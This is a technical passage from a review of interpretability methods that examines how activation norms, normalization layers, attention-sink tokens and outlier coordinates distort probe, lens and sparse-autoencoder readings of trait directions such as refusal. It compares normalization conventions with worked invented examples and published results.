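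Re-estimating a direction at each layer has a different weakness, since directions with the same label may represent different things. An early-layer direction might reflect the words in the prompt, and a late-layer one the reply the model is about to give. Comparing two traits at the same layer avoids part of this problem. The risk-taking study computes the cosine between two directions within each layer and then averages the cosines. Averaging each direction over all layers first would combine nearly orthogonal vectors and lose the relationship between the traits.

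### Refusal directions in six models

Vu and Nguyen measured both kinds of direction for refusal in six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 416 harmful and 512 harmless requests, and recorded the activation at each request's last token after every normalization layer. Each block has two such layers, so they obtained two difference-in-means directions per block.

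Activation norms grew with depth in all six models, but the growth curves differed even between models in the same family. The mean projections of the normalized activations onto each layer's own direction had opposite signs for harmful and harmless requests, and the gap between the two classes widened with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gap grew gradually, levelled off, and then grew sharply near the last layer.

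Because the projections come from normalized activations, growth in the residual stream's norm can't explain the separation. But the projections still include each normalization layer's gains, so they aren't cosine scores. If one layer's gains were all twice as large as another's, its projections would be twice as large for the same activation. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the late rise reflects a filtering step before the model produces a token, and they exclude that point when choosing a direction. Larger gains near the end would be a simpler explanation. Dividing each projection by the length of the normalized activation would test it.

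The classes' mean projections also had to differ in the expected order. When the direction comes from the same texts that are projected onto it, the gap between the mean projections equals the length of the difference in means, which is never negative. Even two random groups of prompts would show some gap. The opposite signs are more informative because the construction doesn't guarantee them.

For the carried version, Vu and Nguyen took the direction most similar on average to those at the other layers and projected every layer's activations onto it. The signal grew through the early and middle layers, peaked at an intermediate depth and then weakened somewhat, but it still separated harmful from harmless requests in the deepest layers. The weakening could mean that the model represents refusal less strongly in the later layers or that the direction has rotated. Directions from layers where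 refusal was strong had high cosine similarity with each other, so the refusal direction seems to change less across layers than the risk-taking direction did. It is hard to say why, because the two studies differ in models, prompts and traits.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is a widely used tool that applies fixed directions at every layer. The researcher known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to estimate which next token a model favours partway through its computation. As Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, describe it, the method passes an intermediate activation through the model's last normalization layer and then through the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores:

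LogitLens(h) = Norm_final(h) × W_U

Each column of W_U is the direction for one token. The lens therefore compares an activation from any layer with 50,000 or more directions that the model learned to use after its final layer.

The final normalization corrects for an activation's length, but not for how that length is distributed across coordinates. Its gains are suited to last-layer activations. A coordinate that is typically large there may have a small gain, which suppresses the same coordinate at an earlier layer where it is already small. A few very large coordinates can also raise the root mean square enough that normalization shrinks all the others. For example, if one of an activation's 4,096 coordinates is 200 and the rest are 1 or −1, the root mean square is about 3.3, so RMSNorm would shrink the rest to less than a third of their size.

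The lens also leaves out everything that later blocks would have added. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that in a pre-norm model this is the same as setting the output of every later sublayer to zero. If those outputs have a consistent average, the last layer may rely on it, and removing them puts the model in an unusual state.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that these problems can be severe. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.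 By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues also showed that rescaling would not be enough. In Pythia 12B, they used a measure that ignores overall size to compare different layers' covariance matrices, which describe how coordinates vary together. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. After they removed these coordinates, the matrices still became steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased.

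A trait may therefore be present in the model at earlier layers than the logit lens suggests. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three forms of sycophancy were most distinct in the activations at layer 18, but the logit lens gave almost identical token predictions for all three until about layer 23. The lens probably doesn't account for all of the delay, because the model seems to distinguish the three forms some layers before the difference affects its output. Removing the relevant directions at layer 18 had little effect on the output, whereas removing them at layer 22 or 26, depending on the form, disrupted it 80 times as much.

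Fixed output directions can still give meaningful readings. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the lens to a chess network that normalizes its residual stream after each addition, then played the layers' move predictions against one another. Predictions from the input alone reached a rating of 351, those from layer 10 reached 1,082, and the full network reached 2,268. Some correct solutions to chess puzzles appeared at intermediate layers but were missing from the final output. Ordinary norm growth is an unlikely cause in this network. Steering against a bias toward safe moves in the later layers recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

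The tuned lens tries to correct the logit lens by learning a translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's directions into those the last layer uses, and the vector b stands in for the average contribution of the skipped blocks. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train A and b so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one. Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Unlike the logit lens, however, its reading depends on the activation's norm, because doubling h doubles A h but leaves b unchanged.

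A translation learned at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78). It was also larger when a translation was transferred from a layer with the outlier coordinates to one without them than in the reverse direction.

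## Norm differences between tokens, and whether the norm carries the trait

Norms also differ between tokens at the same layer. In many models, one token near the start of a text has a norm about ten or more times as large as the others, and that token can determine the text's average projection. Norms vary less among the remaining tokens, and only experiments can show whether that variation contains information about a trait.

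### How averaging weights the tokens

Many probes average the raw projection over the n tokens of a text. If each token has norm r and cosine score c, the average is

mean raw projection = (r₁c₁ + … + rₙcₙ) / n = (mean norm) × (norm-weighted mean of the cosine scores)

A token's weight in the second factor is its norm divided by the sum of all the norms.

In an invented text of 100 tokens, the first token has a norm of 5,000 and a cosine score of −0.10, while the other 99 each have a norm of 50 and a cosine score of 0.10. The first token's projection is −500, and the others have projections of 5 each, or 495 in total. The mean projection is therefore −0.05, but it would be 5.0 without the first token. The first token has this much effect because the mean projection weights each cosine score by the token's norm, and the first token has about half of the total norm. The mean cosine score, which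 weights all tokens equally, is 0.098.

The first token contributes −500 however long the text is, so the mean projection also depends on length.

| Ordinary tokens | Mean projection with the first token | Mean projection without it | Mean cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | −20.25 | 5.0 | 0.090 |
| 99 | −0.05 | 5.0 | 0.098 |
| 999 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.100 |

A researcher who compared short texts with long ones could mistake this for a difference in the trait.

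Averaging the activations first and then taking the cosine doesn't solve the problem. That cosine is the mean projection divided by the length of the averaged activation, so in the 100-token text it is still slightly negative. Taking the highest projection of any token can be worse, because a first token with a cosine of 0.01 would have a projection of 50, ten times that of any other token. Shafran and colleagues avoid this by using each sentence's highest cosine similarity as its score.

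### Attention-sink tokens

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, even if none of the tokens it can attend to is relevant. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* explains, the surplus weight accumulates on a token with little content. This token, called an attention sink, is usually the first, which every later token can attend to, but it can also be a delimiter such as a full stop. It often has a very large norm because a few of its coordinates, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones.

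*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these coordinates through Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 56 sublayers, the MLPs at sublayers 8 and 10 add the extreme values, which stay in the residual stream until sublayers 54 and 55 add values of similar size and opposite sign. The activations a probe reads at almost any layer after the first sixth of the network will therefore contain them.

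The affected coordinates also keep nearly the same ratios to one another, so sink tokens point in almost the same direction whatever the text. Their cosine with a trait direction must then be close to constant at a given layer. In the invented example, the first token's −0.10 would depend almost entirely on the model and the trait direction rather than on the text.

A token can be an attention sink without having a large norm. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 early in the network. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, after which the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer. Yet the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. The fine-tuning penalized unequal norms, but the first token's norm also changed in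 runs without the penalty. Sun and colleagues likewise found that changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place.

Researchers who want to exclude extreme tokens from an average should therefore look at norms rather than attention weights. Excluding the first token by default may not be enough, because *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that the sink's position varied between training runs and wasn't always the first. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed also shared none of their three largest sink coordinates.

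### How a sink can distort the trait direction

Sink tokens can also distort the difference in means. If a text has n tokens, its average activation contains s/n, where s is the sink token's activation. Because s is nearly the same for every text, it cancels when the researcher subtracts one class mean from the other, provided that both classes have texts of the same length. Otherwise the difference in means contains a remainder of

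s × (1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the text lengths in the two classes. Suppose s has a norm of 5,000, texts with the trait have 50 tokens, and texts without it have 100. The remainder then has a length of 50. If the real trait difference has a length of 5 and is at right angles to s, the resulting direction has a cosine of only 0.10 with the real one.

Such a direction mostly measures text length. It could still classify held-out texts very accurately if they had the same difference in length, so a good test score wouldn't reveal the mistake, but matching the lengths of the two classes would.

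Karny and colleagues average only over the tokens of the model's response, which excludes an attention sink at the start of the prompt. A delimiter within the response could still act as a sink.

### How much norms vary in practice

Aparin and Gaintseva studied whether concepts depend on an activation's direction or its length. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). They also measured how much norms vary on ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific papers. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, three quarters of the way through each network.

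| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

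In the Llama and Qwen models, the last prompt token has a similar norm from one text to the next, but norms vary enormously over all prompt tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this mainly to the first few positions, where the first token behaves like an attention sink. Including more of the later tokens dilutes the effect. The invented text above has a variation of 495%, close to the 479% of Qwen2.5-7B, so its numbers are not far-fetched. (Other combinations of norms and prompt lengths would give the same percentage.)

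Gemma is different because the norm varies widely even at the last token, from 17% of the mean on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's additional normalization layers are the cause, but they didn't test this. An activation one standard deviation above Gemma's mean norm is 3.2 times as long as one the same distance below it, so its raw projection is larger by the same factor when their cosine scores are equal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio is only 1.2.

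The low figures for Llama and Qwen don't guarantee that a threshold will transfer between kinds of text. Each is an average of ten percentages, one per text collection, so it omits any difference in mean norm between collections. If norms averaged 50 on news and 75 on code, with little variation within either, the table would still show a low percentage.

### Probes with and without the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes per model and dataset to find out where the information about each concept lies. One used the raw activation, one used the activation scaled to length one, and one used only the norm. These are the accuracies for three of the models.

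| Dataset | Model | Raw activation | Length one | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| SST-2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| SST-2 | Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |

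Scaling the activations to length one changed the probes' accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would score about 50%. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the models represent these concepts mainly through direction, which agrees with the results of the grammar probes in GPT-2. Truthfulness may be a slight exception, because the norm-only probe scored above 50% in all seven models. But its average was only 54%, and the seven results are not independent because the models saw the same questions.

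This is good evidence that a trained probe works almost as well without the norm. It is weaker evidence that keeping the norm does no harm, because the norm hardly varied in the Llama and Qwen models if the probes used the last token, as the steering directions did. In the earlier example with average cosine scores of 0.15 and 0.05, a threshold on the cosine misclassifies 4.8% of texts. If norms vary by 8%, a threshold on the raw projection misclassifies about 5.5%, a difference that would be easy to miss.

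Gemma provides a stronger test. If half the texts in the same example have a norm of 25 and the other half a norm of 75, a variation of 50%, even the best threshold on the raw projection misclassifies about 20% of them, compared with 4.8% for the cosine. Yet in Gemma, the raw activations gave slightly better accuracy than the scaled ones on three of the four datasets.

A likely explanation is that a trained probe can estimate the norm from other parts of the activation. Suppose all activations have a cosine of 0.5 with some shared direction m, so that m·h is half the norm. Then the condition

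u·h − 0.2 × (m·h) > 0

holds exactly when the cosine with u exceeds 0.10, whatever the norm. A linear probe can learn this combination, whereas a difference in means with a fixed threshold can't. The equal accuracies therefore don't show that the simpler method would do as well on Gemma.

These results also don't show that a threshold transfers. Training could have fitted each probe to the typical norms of one model and one dataset, including any unusually large ones. One could test transfer by training a probe on last prompt tokens and applying it, with its threshold unchanged, to generated tokens or another collection of texts.

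Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the seven models on every dataset. Its varying norms probably aren't the reason, because removing that variation didn't help. Some coordinates may be so much larger than others that they hide the rest. Scaling the whole vector wouldn't change this, but standardizing each coordinate might correct it.

The norm-only probe can detect a trait that makes activations longer or shorter on average, but not one that makes some activations unusually long and others unusually short, because a linear probe on a single number has only one cut-off.

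### What changing only the norm does

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the norm while holding the concept's cosine score fixed. They replaced each activation with

h′ = β × r × (g·u + √(1 − g²)·v)

As before, r is the original norm, u the concept direction, g the target cosine, and v the direction of the rest of the activation. β scales the norm without changing the cosine. Steering was applied at one layer, three quarters of the way through the network. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text relative to the unsteered model, and the change in the concept measure (such as the share of positive replies) in percentage points.

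| Target cosine | Relative perplexity, β = 1 | Relative perplexity, β = 1.2 | Concept change, β = 1 | Concept change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and changed the concept measure by only 1.4 points, so the norm affected fluency much more than it affected the concept. The practical benefit is small, because the extra length made almost no difference at 0.3, where the model is still fairly fluent, and perplexity at 0.7 was more than 80 times normal even with the extra length.

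Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the other information the model needs. This is hard to reconcile with the next normalization layer, which divides out the extra length. The length could still matter later, because subsequent sublayers add their outputs to the activation at full scale. If steering disturbs those outputs, a longer activation would reduce their influence.

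This also helps explain why adding a vector, which makes the activation longer, can work better than rotating the activation at a fixed norm. If an activation starts perpendicular to the concept direction, reaching a cosine of 0.5 by addition increases its norm by 15%, and reaching 0.7 increases it by 40%. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose how much to steer each token separately, addition gave lower perplexity than rotation at high targets, and usually better accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

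Fluency depended on more than whether the norms were preserved. When Aparin and Gaintseva added one fixed vector to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference. Rotating every token by one fixed angle also preserved the norms, but led to much higher perplexity at strong settings. They attribute this to how far individual tokens turn. Sink tokens may be part of the reason. Adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to a sink token's activation of norm 5,000 turns it by about half a degree, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other token.

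### Neurons that regulate confidence

The best-studied effect of the norm on a model's output is on its confidence. The final normalization layer feeds the matrix that produces the token scores, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor brings the probabilities closer together without changing which token is most likely.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last MLP that do this. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the scores, and these neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. If a neuron adds a vector of length b at right angles to a stream of norm r, the final normalization multiplies everything else by

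r / √(r² + b²)

Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and all others are negligible. The first token then has a probability of 88%. If b is as large as r, the scores fall to 2.8 and 1.4, and the first token's probability falls to 80%, but it remains the most likely.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss changed, first with the LayerNorm scale free to change and then with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six confidence neurons, the loss changed much less when the scale was held constant, so most of their effect came through the normalization. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

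One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident when a passage repeats. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its average during the repetition reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested the same mechanism by removing the normalization. Fixing any of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86 and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.034 instead of about 0.019. (The paper prints the lower figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval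 of 0.018 to 0.020.) The paper acknowledges that losing the confidence neurons probably explains only part of the overconfidence. Fine-tuning the model with its LayerNorms intact also weakened these neurons.

In these results, confidence depends on the share of the final activation that lies in the dimensions that hardly affect the scores. If every coordinate doubled, the normalization would cancel the change and confidence would stay the same, so the results don't show that the output depends on the norm itself. The share is a property of the activation's direction, and a probe along those dimensions could therefore detect it. A norm-only probe would work only if the rest of the activation had a fairly constant length.

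Confidence neurons also affect cosine scores for unrelated traits. If the final activation has a norm of 50 and a trait projection of 5, its cosine score is 0.10. Adding a vector of norm 50 at right angles to both the activation and the trait direction leaves the projection at 5 but lowers the cosine to 0.07. At the last layer, the cosine score can therefore fall just because the model is less certain about the next token. The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are all in the last MLP, so they can't affect a probe at a middle layer.

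### Sparse autoencoders that score by cosine

Norm differences also cause a problem when a method must choose among many directions to describe an activation. A sparse autoencoder usually scores every feature in its learned dictionary by a dot product with the activation and keeps only the highest scores. One common version keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so tokens with large norms can receive a disproportionate number of the selected features.

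Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

score = e^b × ‖x‖^a × cos(x, w) + constant

where x is the activation after subtracting a learned offset, w is the feature's direction, and a and b are learned. If a is 0, the norm has no effect, and if a is 1, the score is a dot product again. In Qwen3-8B, training settled on a value of 0.26 when all features shared one a. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Training started from 0, however, so these values show that there was little pressure to move towards the dot product, but not that training would have moved away from it.

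The new autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as the standard one, explaining 77% of the variance. To test whether single features matched recognizable concepts, Naihin and Stambler classified texts from eight datasets using only the best feature for each dataset. Accuracy was 66.7% with the dot product and 81.3% with the cosine version that gave each feature its own a.

They attribute the difference to wasted features. Of the 64,450 active features in the standard dictionary, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. In one training run, restricting both dictionaries to their shared features reduced the advantage from 14.9 points to 2.0. This fits with Aparin and Gaintseva's probes, in that the norm matters little once a good direction is available.

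Another of their tests suggests a different explanation. When they scored a trained dictionary with the other formula, without retraining it, classification accuracy moved to the level typical of that formula. So the standard dictionary must already have contained many useful directions that the dot product obscured, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it never learned them.

Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the norms of randomly paired tokens to show that the model itself relies on direction. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence. But the comparison is uneven, because swapping directions replaces nearly all of a token's content, while swapping norms may only slightly change the length of its vector.

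The cosine score gained 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, but its advantage disappeared at deep layers in two Pythia models and Falcon-7B, all of which use LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's centring lets some information about the norm through, but LayerNorm removes the overall scale just as RMSNorm does, and they describe the question as open. The cosine version was also more sensitive to changes in scale. When they multiplied activations by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, its explained variance fell by 4.5% to 5.8%, compared with 1.8% to 3.4% for the standard version. Descriptions written and tested by a language model fitted about a fifth of the features in either kind of dictionary.

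Sentiment was the only one of the eight tasks on which the dot product did better, by 3.5 points. Naihin and Stambler take this as a sign that the norm contains information about sentiment. However, Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-only probes were near chance on both of their sentiment datasets. The two findings are compatible if words that express an opinion have larger norms whether they are positive or negative. The norm would then give more weight to the words that distinguish praise from criticism, without itself indicating which one is present. Comparing norm-weighted and equally weighted averages of the same sentiment scores would test this.

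## Which normalization conventions make readings comparable

The right normalization depends on the question, because each convention removes some differences between readings and leaves others. Dividing by the norm removes differences in vector length. Readings from two models can still differ because neutral text projects to different values in each, because a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, or because projections scatter more widely in one model than in the other.

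### Seven conventions

| Convention | Formula | Insensitive to | Question it answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | u·h | content at right angles to u | Does this text pass a threshold set on similar texts at the same layer? | Norms differ between layers, models or tokens |
| Projection over the layer's mean norm | u·h / (mean of ‖h‖) | the layer's overall scale | How large is the trait component for a layer of this scale? | Tokens differ in norm, or attention-sink tokens inflate the mean |
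| Cosine score | u·h / ‖h‖ | each token's own length | What share of this activation lies along the trait direction? | Activations share a large component, or a few coordinates dominate the norm |
| Projection after the model's own normalization, gain folded in | (γ ⊙ u′)·h / RMS(h) | each token's own length | How strongly does the trait appear in the next sublayer's input? | Gains differ between layers, and the sublayer's weights may ignore the direction |
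| Coordinate-wise standardization | u″·z, where zᵢ = (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ) / (standard deviation of hᵢ) | the offset and scale of each coordinate | Does the result hold when no single coordinate can dominate? | Coordinates are correlated, or some hardly vary and get magnified |
| Baseline z-score | (u·h − b) / s | the layer's scale and any shared offset | Is this reading unusual for this model at this layer? | Neutral prompts are too few or too alike |
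| Standardized separation | (gap between class means) / (spread within a class) | the layer's scale and any shared offset | How well can one threshold separate the two classes here? | It gives no score for a single text, and the threshold may not transfer |

Here b and s are the mean and standard deviation of u·h on neutral prompts, and γ is the vector of gains. The researcher estimates the unit vectors u′ and u″ from the normalized and standardized activations, respectively. For a model with LayerNorm, h has to be centred before the fourth formula applies, and the bias adds a constant.

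The third column holds only if the researcher recomputes the means, norms and standard deviations at every layer of every model. Reusing a standard deviation from a layer whose activations have smaller norms reintroduces the difference in scale.

Some results need no normalization convention. In the owl experiment, Vo and colleagues also found that all twenty of their test prompts had a positive projection at each of the 28 layers. This finding would hold under any of the first three conventions, because dividing by a norm can't change a projection's sign.

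Some scores that look different are the same convention. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, train probes to detect spam and dishonesty, and one of these probes compares an activation with the mean activation of each class, a₊ and a₋. Its score is the difference between the two cosines, which one can rewrite as

cos(h, a₊) − cos(h, a₋) = (h / ‖h‖) · (a₊ / ‖a₊‖ − a₋ / ‖a₋‖)

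The bracket on the right is a fixed vector, so the score is an ordinary cosine score times a constant. The direction is the difference between the two class means after each is scaled to length one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead scales each activation to length one before averaging, so that examples with large norms don't count for more in the class means. It also scales each activation to length one before scoring it.

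Standardized separation can often be recovered from published results. If the projections in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.8, and one of 0.98 to a separation of 2.9. Near the top of the scale, a small difference in AUROC can therefore hide a large difference in separation.

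### Two models with different baselines

In this invented example, a researcher reads the same trait in two models, each with its own trait direction. Activations on neutral texts have the same norm as activations on the text under test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 60 | 300 |
| Raw projection | 3.0 | 18 |
| Cosine score | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Raw projection on neutral text | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 17.7 ± 1.5 |
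| Cosine score on neutral text | 0.040 ± 0.005 | 0.059 ± 0.005 |
| Baseline z-score | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The raw projection is six times as large in model B, mostly because B's activations have five times the norm. Dividing by the norm removes that factor, but B still scores higher. The z-scores reverse the order because only A's reading departs from its neutral baseline. If neutral projections are normally distributed, about 2% of neutral texts would score at least as high as this text in model A, compared with 42% in model B.

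Subtracting the baseline changes the result of the comparison. In cosine units, the text exceeds the neutral average by 0.010 in model A and by 0.001 in model B. Dividing these differences by the spread does not change the comparison further, because the spread is 0.005 in both models.

Baselines like B's arise easily when activations share a common component. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of activations in UniAR, a model that generates both images and text. The average at the middle layers was 0.75 for two text activations, 0.74 for two image activations and 0.65 for one of each. If activations with an average pairwise cosine of 0.75 are each scaled to length one, their mean has a length of √0.75, or 0.87. A trait direction with a cosine of only 0.07 to that mean would give an average cosine score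 of 0.06, whatever the texts were about.

The z-score depends on the choice of neutral prompts, because they determine s. If the researcher had tested model B on ten rewordings of a single question, the spread might have been 0.15 instead of 1.5, and the same excess of 0.3 would have given a z-score of 2.0. Small samples also add error. With 20 neutral prompts, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 16%, which alone makes a z-score of 2.0 compatible with values from about 1.7 to 2.4.

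A z-score also differs from a significance test. Suppose 400 texts average 18 in model B and 400 neutral texts average 17.7. The difference is 2.8 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the two sets differ. But a typical text in the first set is still well inside the neutral range, so the difference would be almost useless for a monitor that judges single texts.

Matched pairs are an alternative to a neutral baseline. *Representation Without Control* (2026) compares prompts in which a gain or loss is final with matched prompts in which it exists only on paper. At layer 18 of a Gemma model, the final version's projection was higher by an average of 417 over 756 training pairs and 137 over 324 pairs from another split. The second gap is about two thirds smaller, but neither gap can be interpreted without a norm or a spread. The paper also reports that the final version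 had the higher projection in 89% of the training pairs and 81% of the others. This share has no units and fell far less than the gap, but it ignores how large the differences are, so it complements the gap and can't replace it.

### Coordinates that dominate the cosine

A cosine weights every coordinate by its size, so one very large coordinate can determine the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied this in the early transformers GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. With 768 coordinates, these figures imply a cosine of about 0.99 between any two tokens.

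The large coordinates often determined the ranking of token pairs too, which a constant offset of this kind would leave intact. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, cosines computed from the remaining coordinates explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected predictions most, and the dominant coordinates' values correlated with a token's position and with punctuation.

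In one study, standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) made cosines between words agree better with human judgements of similarity. It also removed the apparent decline in quality at later layers.

The same problem affects comparisons between trait directions in current models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on outputs from its larger model R1. The training data were 450 prompts from XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process.

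Tsatsos also computed a difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts in each model, and measured the cosine between the base model's direction and the successor's. The next table gives the average cosine for the reasoning models under three conventions. The ranges cover eight rounds of cross-validation, each leaving out a different group of prompts.

| Base model | Coordinates scaled by the base model's standard deviations | Scaled by each model's own | Unscaled (range) |
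|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) |

The two standardized versions never differed by more than 0.013 at the chosen layers. The unscaled cosines were higher and unstable. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B they correspond to rotations of 8 to 51 degrees, even though any two rounds shared most of their prompts. Tsatsos attributes this to the few coordinates with very large values and does not interpret the unscaled cosines.

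The choice of layer may explain part of the range. The layer was selected separately for each round, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B seven rounds used layers 17 to 19 while one used the last layer, where the activations had already passed through the final normalization. But the standardized cosines came from the same layers, and their average had a 95% interval of only ±0.007, so standardization removed most of the instability whether or not the choice of layer caused it.

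The safety direction had rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the reasoning models, by the standardized measure. To find out whether this was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The control directions rotated by similar amounts, and the one for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. Fine-tuning on R1's outputs therefore generally rotates directions in these models by about this much.

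The rotation hardly affected the probes. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 in the reasoning models and by −0.006 to +0.027 in the chat models, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. If the two classes scatter equally in all directions, a rotation by θ should preserve a fraction cos θ of the standardized separation, here 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score, though the figures are uncertain.

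Thresholds transferred much less well. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a different dataset, OR-Bench. The probes' inputs were standardized in both cases, so standardizing coordinates is not enough to make a threshold work on new texts.

Standardizing each coordinate helps cosine similarities more than linear probes, because a probe's weights and bias can already account for a fixed shift and scale in each coordinate, as they can for a normalization layer's centring and gain. Standardizing can still change the learned weights, because the penalty on large weights then treats all coordinates alike.

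Standardization also treats each coordinate separately. If two coordinates rise and fall together, they still count twice. Whitening corrects this by using the full covariance matrix Σ, which records how coordinates vary together. Tyagi and Heimersheim give the formula, in which the trait score before conversion to a probability is

(a₊ − a₋) · Σ⁻¹h

Stretching, rotating or mixing the coordinates in any reversible way doesn't change this score, provided everything is re-estimated afterward. But the score requires inverting a covariance matrix, and in a model with 4,096 coordinates, a matrix estimated from fewer than 4,097 activations has no inverse. Researchers with a few hundred examples therefore have to simplify the matrix, and standardization does so by keeping only the variances.

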